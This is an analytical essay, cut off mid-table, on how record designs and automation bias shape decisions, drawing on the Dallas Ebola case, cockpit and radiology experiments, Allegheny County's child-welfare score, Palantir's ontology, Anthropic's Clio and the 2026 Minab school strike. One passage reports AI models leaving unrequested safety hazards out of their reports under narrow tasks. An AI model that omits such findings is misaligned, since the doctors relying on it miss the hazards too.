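The travel history was a few clicks away, but the fever was much easier to see. The record marked the reading of 103°F with an exclamation point, according to an Associated Press report in West Hawaii Today. The software also calculated a score from 0 to 4 for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An electronic board visible to the whole team highlighted the score in red when it reached 2. HSToday reports that Duncan's score rose from 0 on admission to 3 at discharge.

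Nobody acted on the increase. The nurse who noticed it did not tell the doctor or the nurse who discharged Duncan. His temperature had fallen to 101.2°F after a dose of Tylenol, which may have reassured anyone who saw only the last reading. The score could not have identified Ebola, since many infections raise it, but it was a reason to keep him for more tests. In the hospital, he would have been under observation when his symptoms worsened.

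On the same night, the same team missed both the travel history, which was off the standard screen, and the sepsis score, which the software displayed in red. This is the best evidence in the case against blaming the travel field's position alone. Only missing the travel history could count as an omission error, because the software had flagged the sepsis score.

The panel suspected that staff did not know the board and the score well, because the hospital had introduced the score only recently. Another possibility is alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to warnings after seeing many that required no action. Telling the two apart would require knowing how often the board turned red on an ordinary night and what staff usually did about it. Training would help with unfamiliarity, but alert fatigue calls for fewer or more accurate warnings.

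### What the hospital changed

A team of 20 to 30 people began redesigning the record on 29 September and introduced the first new screens on 13 October. Staff now asked about travel when a patient arrived at the emergency department, and everyone who treated the patient could see the answer. New questions covered contact with Ebola patients and risky activities, such as touching a dead animal. A positive answer produced a pop-up that identified the patient as high-risk and listed the next steps. The screening also covered MERS, another viral disease.

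As well as using software, the hospital gave the emergency nurses a refresher course and held face-to-face training at the start of every shift for several days. Varga said it had also put more emphasis on staff talking to one another.

Since 2003 the hospital group had sent public health authorities data on the symptoms of its emergency patients. In November 2014 this data still contained only the complaint recorded at registration. An official looking at the data for 25 September could have seen Duncan's symptoms but not his travel, because there was no field for it. Ferdinand Velasco, the group's chief health information officer, thought adding one should be straightforward, but there was no standard for how hospitals should collect travel histories. The missing field probably made no difference to Duncan, because a single patient with a headache would not have stood out. It could matter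 if several hospitals each saw one feverish traveller from the same place.

Nobody can tell how much the new screens helped in Dallas, because the hospital moved the question, added alerts and trained its staff within a few weeks, while Ebola was in the news every day. The two nurses' infections do not show whether the screens worked either, because the hospital found them through monitoring that was already under way. A proper test would change only the field's position in some emergency departments, change nothing in others, and compare how often doctors acted on the answer.

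### The cost of more alerts

American doctors became much more alert to Ebola after Duncan's diagnosis. *Clinical Inquiries Regarding Ebola Virus Disease Received by CDC* reports that the number of possible patients the agency was asked about rose from roughly ten a week before it confirmed his case on 30 September to a peak of 227 a week in mid-October. Some hospitals were also changing their screening at the time, but such a sudden rise was probably due more to the news. This supports the view that the hospital first missed Duncan's case in large part because its staff did not expect to see Ebola.

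Most of the new inquiries were false alarms. Of the 650 people whom doctors and health departments asked about between July and mid-November, 490 (75%) had neither been to an affected country nor had contact with an Ebola patient in the United States. Only 118 (18%) had both a risk factor and a symptom that fitted the disease. Somebody had thought each of these inquiries worth making, so an automatic alert with a loose rule could easily produce a higher share of false alarms.

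Suppose an emergency department sees 80,000 patients a year and one in 50 has been abroad in the past four weeks. An alert for any foreign travel would go off 1,600 times a year. If one in ten of these travellers has a fever, requiring both travel and fever would reduce that to 160. If one traveller in 100 has come from a country with Ebola, also limiting the alert to those countries would leave one or two a year. Staff would be much more likely to take an alert that rare seriously.

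The narrow rule has drawbacks too. It would not have worked on an entry that just read "Africa", so the nurse would have to choose a country from a list. It would also miss a traveller from a country where an outbreak had just begun, until somebody updated the rule. Velasco said turning new medical guidelines into working screens still took manual effort.

The hospital's new alert fell between these extremes. Varga said it popped up after a positive answer to any screening question, while Dvorak said it required both a positive travel history and flu-like symptoms. Dvorak called it a "hard stop", a pop-up that interrupts the user's work. The old design had relied on the nurse to document the answer and pass it on. Dvorak thought the new alert was appropriate for Dallas at the time, but was not sure everyone else would agree.

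## Automation bias: experiments and a scoring error in Allegheny County

The team in Dallas missed one fact that was not on the doctor's usual screen and another that the software had flagged. One night is not enough to tell how common either mistake is, but psychologists have measured both by giving people a machine that is usually right and making it fail occasionally.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching and checking for oneself. It can lead to omission errors, such as a pilot overlooking an engine fire because no alarm sounded, and commission errors, such as a pilot shutting down a healthy engine because of a false alarm even though the other instruments look normal. Omission errors matter more for judging a schema, because software cannot flag something it cannot store.

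### A cockpit aid that sometimes failed

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer aid to people who did it without one. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick, which took most of their attention, and press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

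The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events. It failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that it could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

| Events | Average correct, with the aid | Average correct, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
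| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what remains after subtracting the unaided group's other scores from its total.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. The aided students also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students did better. The summary of the 1999 paper states that the unaided students did better, which is true of the twelve events where the aid failed.

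Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With the aid, the students gave about eleven more correct responses on routine events and about six fewer on the other twelve events. If a mistake on one of those twelve did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a routine mistake, the aid would do more harm than good. In a hospital or a welfare agency, the more harmful mistakes may well be those on cases the software fails to flag.

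The students underestimated how many events the aid announced, guessing 81% on average when the figure was 94%. They did not use the attention they saved to follow the target more accurately. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

A second experiment in Skitka's report tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, others that they must, and a third group also learned about omission and commission errors. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Learning about the errors reduced commission errors to 2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 under the usual training, but none of the measures reduced omission errors. It is easy to see why the word "Verify" did not help, since it could not appear when the aid gave no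 instruction. It is more surprising that a second person did not help, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), almost all the pilots in a simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire. Afterwards, the pilots wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

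Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there, so investigators cannot rely on asking people what they checked. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to create that feeling by making pilots accountable, performance did not improve significantly.

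### The public, cadets and the people they judge

Later experiments used tasks closer to the work of governments. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants learned three features to look for, such as the shape of the tail, and had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

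The researchers measured each person's background in AI with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. After receiving AI advice, people with the least background had an estimated 20% chance of switching their answer. The estimate was 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

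Switching can be the right choice, because advice is partly meant to correct wrong answers. The fall from 25% to 16% could therefore mean that better-informed people also rejected more good advice. Some other results count against this explanation. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the accuracy of decisions to switch rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. The results for people with the most AI background are less certain, because only 25 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

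Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and views and knowledge of AI.

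This is encouraging, but military training may not be the cause. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%. That is barely better than guessing, so the public had good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores partly addresses this, but the cadets differed from the public in many other ways.

Both groups also seemed to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of these rounds, but that figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet its count for the public is 1,592 rounds, close to the 1,560 expected if every easier round with AI advice were included (702 people, five rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions). The 45% may therefore include many people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

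Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The design tests whether people will trust a machine over what they see themselves, but not whether they would have checked for themselves if the machine had reported nothing.

People may also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which is called selective adherence. Researchers tested this by giving people predictions of how teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted the predictions. Participants followed algorithms no more than human experts, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. But participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.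 An overseer who checked only how often staff followed the software would miss this, since the average could look reasonable.

Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online volunteers who had no stake in the answer and an incentive to finish quickly. The other four all tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work. When similar studies of experts did find automation bias, the evidence was much weaker.

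### Doctors and language models

One experiment with mammograms is a strong exception. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 scans with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, from the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks.

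| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment probably overstates how often this happens in hospitals, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans. The radiologists had the evidence against the suggestion in front of them, so these were clearly commission errors, made by people doing something like their normal job.

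The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it required extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer to algorithms more when the answer is harder to check independently. If so, the default workflow directly affects automation bias. A doctor who has to open a separate section to check a patient's travel history will probably check it less often than one who sees it beside the diagnosis.

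Advice from a language model might be harder to resist than a category or a warning light, because fluent prose can sound more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. Trials of language models have given mixed results:

- *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors using a language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong.
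- According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an earlier trial found that access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, though the model did well by itself. Another trial found a modest improvement.
- *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. Researchers compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could not reliably tell them apart, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

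The chatbot trial is good evidence that doctors were not simply copying what they read, but weaker evidence about mistakes, because the comparison did not depend on the chatbot being wrong. If the chatbot and the doctors all missed the same question, both sets of notes would lack the answer and still look alike.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) is closer to the problem of what people fail to look for. It describes AI models that omit safety hazards when given a narrow task but report the same hazards in other circumstances. For example, a model asked only to measure a tumour might not mention a fracture on the same scan. The paper predicts that a doctor who trusts the model will also miss the fracture, so the two omissions compound. The cockpit results make this likely, but the paper's evidence is about models, not people.

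### The child-welfare score in Allegheny County

The best evidence that staff can resist a faulty system comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a county hotline worker decides whether to send an investigator. The worker has the caller's account and hundreds of items of data on the family, covering earlier reports, criminal history and other dealings with public agencies. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses this data into a score from 1 to 20.

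De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how the tool worked. One statistical model estimated the chance that the county would later remove a child from home, and another estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again. The tool ranked each model's estimates and converted them to scores from 1 to 20. Each point covered 5% of cases, and 20 meant the highest estimated risk. The worker saw only the highest score for any child in the family. If any child scored 18 or more for removal from home, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker could still decide against an investigation, but needed a supervisor's approval.

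Some time later, the county discovered a fault. When the tool queried the databases during a call, some of the queries wrongly returned zero. Somebody with a long history of contact with the agency could therefore look like somebody with none. Suppose a caller reports concerns about two children, and the fault removes some of their family's history:

| | Correct score | Score with the fault |
|---|---|---|
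| Older child, removal from home | 19 | 14 |
| Older child, another report | 15 | 12 |
| Younger child, removal from home | 13 | 11 |
| Younger child, another report | 16 | 13 |
| Score on the screen | 19 | 14 |
| Supervisor must approve a decision not to investigate | yes | no |

Most real scores were correct or nearly so, and some of the differences had an ordinary cause, such as the agency learning that a different adult was the suspected abuser. But the fault let the researchers study real decisions that trained staff made while seeing wrong scores, a situation the researchers could not ethically have created.

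### What the staff did with wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out cases without a score, cases the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. For each remaining case, they calculated the score the tool should have shown.

The staff were clearly using the tool. The county investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the tool was introduced, but it chose different cases. The investigation rate for cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

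They did not follow the score blindly, though:

| Cases after the tool arrived | Share that staff chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 on the screen, but should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 on the screen, correct or too high | about 30% |
| Mandatory label on the screen, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label on the screen by mistake | 57% |

If staff had relied only on the number, the rates in the first two rows would have been the same. When a case deserved the mandatory label, staff were also about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

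Later decisions suggest that these were sensible choices. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened a child-welfare case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others. These figures do not cover families whom staff decided not to investigate.

The staff were less good at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated fewer of these cases only in the highest score range, and they still investigated 57% of those with a mistaken mandatory label. Some workers may have been discouraged from turning these cases down because they needed a supervisor's approval. Workers may also have preferred to burden a family with an unnecessary investigation rather than miss abuse that could kill a child.

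The researchers also checked whether staff applied the scores differently to different families. After the county introduced the tool, investigation rates rose for both Black and white children who qualified for the mandatory label, slightly more for white children. The rates did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. These results differ from the selective adherence in the teacher experiment, though an analysis of overall rates could miss bias by individual workers.

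### What the staff could see besides the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons for the staff's success. Workers heard the call or read a report of it, and they could open the county's data system themselves. That system still contained the correct history because the fault was in the tool's queries. The workers had also done the job without a score and knew how to read the raw records. New staff who have always had a score might not do as well.

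The screen did not show which facts had gone into the score. The researchers think that if it had, a worker might have noticed a zero where there should have been a three, and the county might have found the fault sooner. But they think the worker might also have trusted the list and not opened the data system at all.

The staff may not have noticed that any particular score was wrong. A family whose score was five points too low would often have had a longer history, and perhaps a more alarming call, than another family with the same score. A worker who formed an independent opinion from the call and the records would treat the two families differently without suspecting a fault. This protects children only as long as workers keep forming their own opinions. An agency that cut the time for each call, on the grounds that the score already summarised the records, could lose this protection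 without noticing.

Screening calls made omission errors less likely than in the cockpit. Every call required a decision, so a worker who saw a low score still had the caller's account to consider. The students with the joystick had to notice an event before they had anything to decide. In Allegheny, the equivalent of a gauge change that went unannounced would be a child nobody had called about, and the hotline's records contain no such children.

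*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* is also unusual among studies of government algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews research in which people typically overrode an algorithm's advice at the wrong times. Judges across the United States often overrode risk scores, usually making outcomes worse. Police officers followed wrong advice even when their task was to oversee the algorithm. The review cites these findings as reason to doubt that laws requiring a human to check the software give much protection.

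The two findings are compatible. In Allegheny the tool was wrong because it had lost facts that staff could find on another screen. If a score is wrong because a family's future is hard to predict, staff can't look up the answer, and their hunches may be worse than the model's predictions. Human checking seems to work best when the checker has good information that the tool did not use.

That condition is often missing when the problem is the schema. Staff could work around the bad query because the county had recorded the family's history in its data system. If the county had never had a field for some important fact, such as a grandmother caring for the children every weekend, that fact would have been missing from both the score and the data system. Only the caller could have supplied it, and the worker might have had to know to ask.

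### An experiment that would isolate the schema

Most of this research varies whether the machine is right but keeps its categories fixed. The mammogram study did not change the BI-RADS scale, and the aircraft experiments always offered the same two answers. The fault-tree experiments did vary the categories, but participants made one estimate on paper and had no records to search. Researchers could test how far a schema affects what staff notice by showing similar groups of people the same facts through two different schemas.

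Suppose 40 reports to a child-welfare agency contain two patterns. One man has lived with the mothers in three families, and four other families rent unheated flats from the same landlord. No single report looks serious enough to draw attention to either pattern.

| | Schema A | Schema B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the home | separate records with person numbers | named in the free-text note |
| Landlords | named in the free-text note | separate records with landlord numbers |
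| All other fields, and the opening screen | the same | the same |

Both versions contain all the facts and require about the same amount of reading. Each group can find one pattern by following a link and the other only by reading the notes. If one group happened to be more diligent, it would do better on both patterns, so the researchers could distinguish diligence from the effect of the schema.

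The participants should be working caseworkers, and chance should decide which version each of them gets. They would have the same training and the same time limit, and the software would flag nothing. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Caseworkers read the reports and search them freely while the software logs what they open.
2. They write down anything that the agency should look into across the cases. Nobody mentions adults or landlords.
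3. The researchers then ask whether any adult appears in more than one family, and whether any families share a landlord.
4. Caseworkers search again and answer.

The order of the steps shows whether people missed the man because they didn't think to look or because the search was too hard. If people using Schema B miss him in step 2 but find him easily in step 4, the facts were accessible and the schema affected what they thought to look for. If they still cannot find him in step 4, the schema made the search too hard. The researchers should also count false alarms, since a system with many links may lead people to see patterns in coincidences.

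Suppose 50% of caseworkers mention the man when adults have their own records and 30% when they do not. A study would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more people than took part in the cockpit experiment, but far fewer than in the aircraft surveys.

The same materials could test an AI advisor. Some caseworkers in each group would also get a language model's summary of the 40 reports, written from either the structured fields alone or the fields and the notes. A summary that includes the notes might point out the man in either version and remove most of the schema's effect. A summary based only on the fields might increase the effect, because caseworkers who trust it could stop reading the notes. The researchers could test the default workflow separately by keeping Schema A and moving the adults'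 records from the opening screen to a second one.

An afternoon experiment with fictional cases would miss some of what happens in a real office, where somebody might recognise the man's name over lunch, or an agency that keeps no records of landlords might stop asking families about them. Measuring those effects would require running the two schemas in similar offices for a year or more and having an independent team read the original calls to find out what each office had missed.

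## Officials who see the world through AI advisors

Police chiefs and ministers have always depended on summaries that other people write. When a language model writes the summary, what goes missing depends on which material the model can search and how much it is free to leave out. The van from the town with four tables, which appeared in two officers' notes but in no field, shows how three possible arrangements differ:

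| What the model does | What it could tell the chief about the van | How the van could still get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions by searching the fixed fields | nothing | the chief gets a correct count of burglaries and no hint that the notes hold more |
| Reads the notes and groups similar incidents | two burglaries involved a van and a ladder | the model groups the incidents by what the thief took |
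| Reads everything and writes the morning briefing | the same, if the van makes the briefing | the model ranks two ordinary burglaries below a stabbing and leaves them out |

Real products often combine these arrangements, but a fix for one kind of loss may do nothing for another.

### One question put to Palantir's ontology

In *Connecting AI to Decisions with the Palantir Ontology*, Krishnaswamy, Palantir's chief architect, gives the company's account of how language models work through a schema. His example is a fictional medical equipment manufacturer, Titan Industries, which loses a supplier of the raw material for surgical masks. Titan's ontology stores suppliers, stock, production and customer orders as objects with properties and links, and AI assistants can follow the links much as a person would by clicking. One assistant, "Disruption Bot", also searches reports on earlier shortages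 and runs Titan's planning models. It proposes a plan based on a newer model that the analysts had not considered, and a human reviews the plan.

Suppose a manager asks the assistant which customers should get the remaining masks. The assistant could work like this:

1. It finds the supplier and follows the links to the raw material.
2. It follows the links from the material to the mask production that needs it, and from there to the outstanding orders.
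3. It looks up the revenue at stake in each order, which is the figure Krishnaswamy mentions for setting priorities, and ranks the orders.

| Customer | Value of order (stored) | Days until the customer runs out of masks (not stored) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital chain | $400,000 | 40 |
| Wholesaler | $250,000 | 60 |
| Rural clinic | $6,000 | 2 |

The clinic comes last. Its nurse may have told Titan's delivery driver that the masks were nearly gone, but the ontology has no property for a customer's own stock, so the assistant cannot retrieve that information. An analyst writing this query by hand would discover that the field did not exist, but the manager asked in plain English and got a fluent answer. A good assistant might add that it had no information on what customers had left, but the manager can't count on that.

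Krishnaswamy's assistants can also search customer feedback and the "relevant sections" of unstructured documents. The assistant might have found the clinic's problem if the clinic had written it down and whoever connected the documents had thought that section relevant. He calls the ontology a "full-fidelity" representation, in contrast to older tables that flatten a company's operations into "narrow schemas". The ontology is broader than those tables, but it still omits anything that nobody added to its list of objects, properties and links.

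The same access rules apply to the assistants as to people. This is sensible, but it means two officials who ask the same question may get different answers without knowing why. If a police force hides gang membership from patrol officers, an assistant's summary for a patrol officer would leave it out too.

The ontology also records each decision, along with the data and the application behind it, which is far more than the Los Angeles auditor had. Krishnaswamy suggests using these records to train models, which could create a feedback loop. If Titan's managers accept the revenue ranking for a year, the records will show experienced staff sending scarce masks to the biggest customers, but not that the clinic ran out. A model trained on those records will learn to recommend the same allocation.

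### How Clio makes its own categories

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built a system to find uses of Claude that its staff had not thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user asked for. It leaves out private details.
2. Another program turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
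3. A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, so that each answer joins the group whose average is closest to it.
4. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary.
5. A model arranges the groups under broader headings, and staff explore them on a map or a tree.

In one chat from a public collection, a player of the Roblox game *Jailbreak* asked why their crew would want to play ranked matches while the top crews were online. Clio put the chat in a group about competitive gaming strategies, under a heading that also covered the business of sports. The top heading was "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment". An executive who read only the top level would learn very little about the player's question, though they could open the lower levels to find out more.

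People's choices affect what Clio finds, even though nobody gave it a list of topics. Clio will probably group a curt request and a polite one about the same software bug together if the question in step 1 is about the conversation's topic, but it may not if the question is about the user's style of asking. Staff also choose the number of groups. For ordinary reports, Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts to protect privacy, since a group of three people might be identifiable.

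To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats in several languages from a known list of categories. Clio sorted them back into the right broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Because every chat came from a category on the list, the test gives little information about how Clio handles conversations that fit no category, and finding those is a large part of its purpose.

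The better evidence for that purpose comes from real use. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, so a reviewer who judged each one separately would have had no reason to act. Staff investigated, concluded the accounts were working together, and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many such networks Clio missed, and probably nobody knows.

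Clio's developers acknowledge that it can't prove something is absent and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. In a sample of 100,000 conversations with a minimum group size of 50, for example, a use would have to make up at least one in every 2,000 conversations to appear at all. Anthropic's safety staff drop the minimum size, so they can see smaller groups than the public reports show, and they can trace results back to accounts.

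Another limit, which matters more for police forces and welfare agencies, is that Clio groups similar texts without establishing whether they concern the same person or thing. A similar system could discover that burglars in the town often climb onto roofs, and so make up for a type field that is too coarse, but an agency would still need identifiers to establish that one van was at both houses. Clio's instructions to remove identifying details would make such links even harder to find.

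Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations with a language model would cost $48.81, about nine-tenths of it for reading and summarising each one. A person who spent five minutes on each would need more than four years of full-time work.

In February 2025 Anthropic launched its Economic Index, which used Clio to match conversations to a standard list of work tasks from the US Department of Labor. Clio had been built to avoid preset categories, but using them here let economists compare the results with employment statistics. Other researchers have examined Clio's privacy protections. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), for example, studies how private information could be extracted from the kind of summaries Clio produces.

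### Whether the old limits loosen or tighten

The best argument that language models loosen the limits of a schema is that they let an agency decide later what to look for in its old records. If a town's police decide in December that they should have been recording vehicles, a model can go back through the year's notes and list every vehicle mentioned. With a form, the new field would be blank for every old incident. The Swiss analysts who searched reports for bridges and towers did this by hand, one request at a time. A model could do it for every request, but it would find nothing where an officer had left the notes blank.

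An AI model's categories are harder to inspect than a form's. Anyone can print a form's list of permitted values and check it for gaps, such as a missing code for falling out of a tree. A model has no such list, and if an overseer asks it to name its categories, the answer may not match how it actually sorts the next thousand reports. A new version of the model may also sort them differently.

The assumptions in a model's outputs can also be hard to shift. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, then varied the prompt, for example by adding that the user was from Iran. The picture changed to the model's version of an Iranian style, but the tree still had a lone trunk, symmetrical branches and no visible roots. A botanist might have drawn the roots and the fungi that connect them to other trees. The researchers also analysed the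 answers of four chatbots and the design of a simulation built from AI agents. They concluded that other ways of seeing a subject can be present in the training data but rarely appear in the output, so adding more varied data may not be enough.

They are concerned with what people come to regard as possible. In one of their examples, a model used in therapy might treat healing as an individual matter and never mention the possibility of a community healing together. A welfare agency could have a similar problem if its model attributed each family's troubles to the parents' behaviour and never mentioned the landlord.

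Haghighi and colleagues present these exercises as a kind of thought experiment and don't claim they are representative. The chatbots were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard, all now old. A tree is also an easy case, because anyone who wants roots can ask for them. It is harder for an official to know that there is something to ask for.

If many institutions use the same model, they may miss the same things. Suppose each of three agencies has a 30% chance of overlooking a new form of fraud. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three overlook it is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three get their summaries from one model with the same instructions, that chance could be as high as 30%. Real agencies were never fully independent, since many already used the same official classifications and bought software from the same companies. One advantage of a shared model is that its supplier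 can correct a fault for everyone at once.

The loss is probably greatest when the model also selects what to report. Reducing 400 overnight incidents to five items for a police chief is an example of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption. Like the students in the cockpit experiment, the chief gets no prompt to look for the other 395. The instructions for the briefing act as a schema. If they specify threats to public safety, the model may leave out a run of complaints about one officer, even though it processed all of them.

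Human aides also choose what an official sees, and a busy aide keeps no record of what they left out. A model can cheaply list twenty items it nearly included or write a second briefing under different instructions. This would make its selection easier to check than an aide's, as long as someone reads the extra material.

### Putting civilians into targeting software

In 2026, Palantir began to present its military software as a way to protect civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects this focus to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. *Palantir hires a former Democratic senator as it faces scrutiny* (Garrett, 2026) reported the same month that the company had hired Jon Tester. Whatever the company's political motives, it helps to judge whether such software would work by looking at a strike in which information about civilians existed but did not reach the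 people who needed it.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 123 children. The official target database still listed the building as a naval facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the target database. Others reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated its entry.

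This comes close to passing the test for blaming a schema. The military had the information, the missing link between the two systems is easy to name, and connecting them seems feasible. But several other causes contributed:

- Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform had warned users to check old intelligence again, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates. KEYT carries a later account in which senior commanders bypassed the warnings in a rush to provide targets.
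- In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* put the blame on human reviewers with outdated information. Public sources showed a school there, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.
- An unreleased Pentagon review lists overreliance on AI as a cause, along with old imagery, flawed intelligence and staffing cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays this from a Bloomberg investigation.

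These accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date and differ mainly on who or what should have caught it. If CNN's sources are right, the software flagged the problem, and the commanders' decision to go ahead was a failure of policy rather than of the schema. Even so, a warning that a file is old is much weaker than a note that the building is a school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If many of the files were old, commanders would have seen the warning too often to learn much from it about any one target.

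To represent civilians properly, software would need a record for each school, clinic or mosque, not just a map symbol. Each record would need a location, a source and the date somebody last confirmed it. The schema would also have to distinguish "we looked and found no civilians" from "nobody has looked". Otherwise, an empty map would appear to show a place with no civilians, just as a gunshot victim's missing score in Chicago could look like a low one. The default workflow also matters, because officers are more likely to consider a record that blocks approval of a strike until they deal with it than one that opens only if they click on it.

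Somebody has to keep those records up to date. The Pentagon had teams that helped draw up lists of sites not to strike, including schools, and advised commanders on where civilians were concentrated. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by 90%. The cuts would make any software that relied on their lists worse, however well Palantir designed the ontology.

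Supporters of AI in targeting have a reasonable case. Lauren Spink works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a charity that campaigns for fewer civilian casualties. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, she sees potential for AI to improve militaries' record on protecting civilians, and thinks humans should remain accountable. A program that compares new satellite images with old ones could well have detected the walls at Minab.

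There is not much evidence yet that this happens in practice. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, looked at Somalia, where American forces introduced the image-recognition software of Project Maven in December 2017. He found no evidence that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which come from the monitoring group Airwars:

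| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
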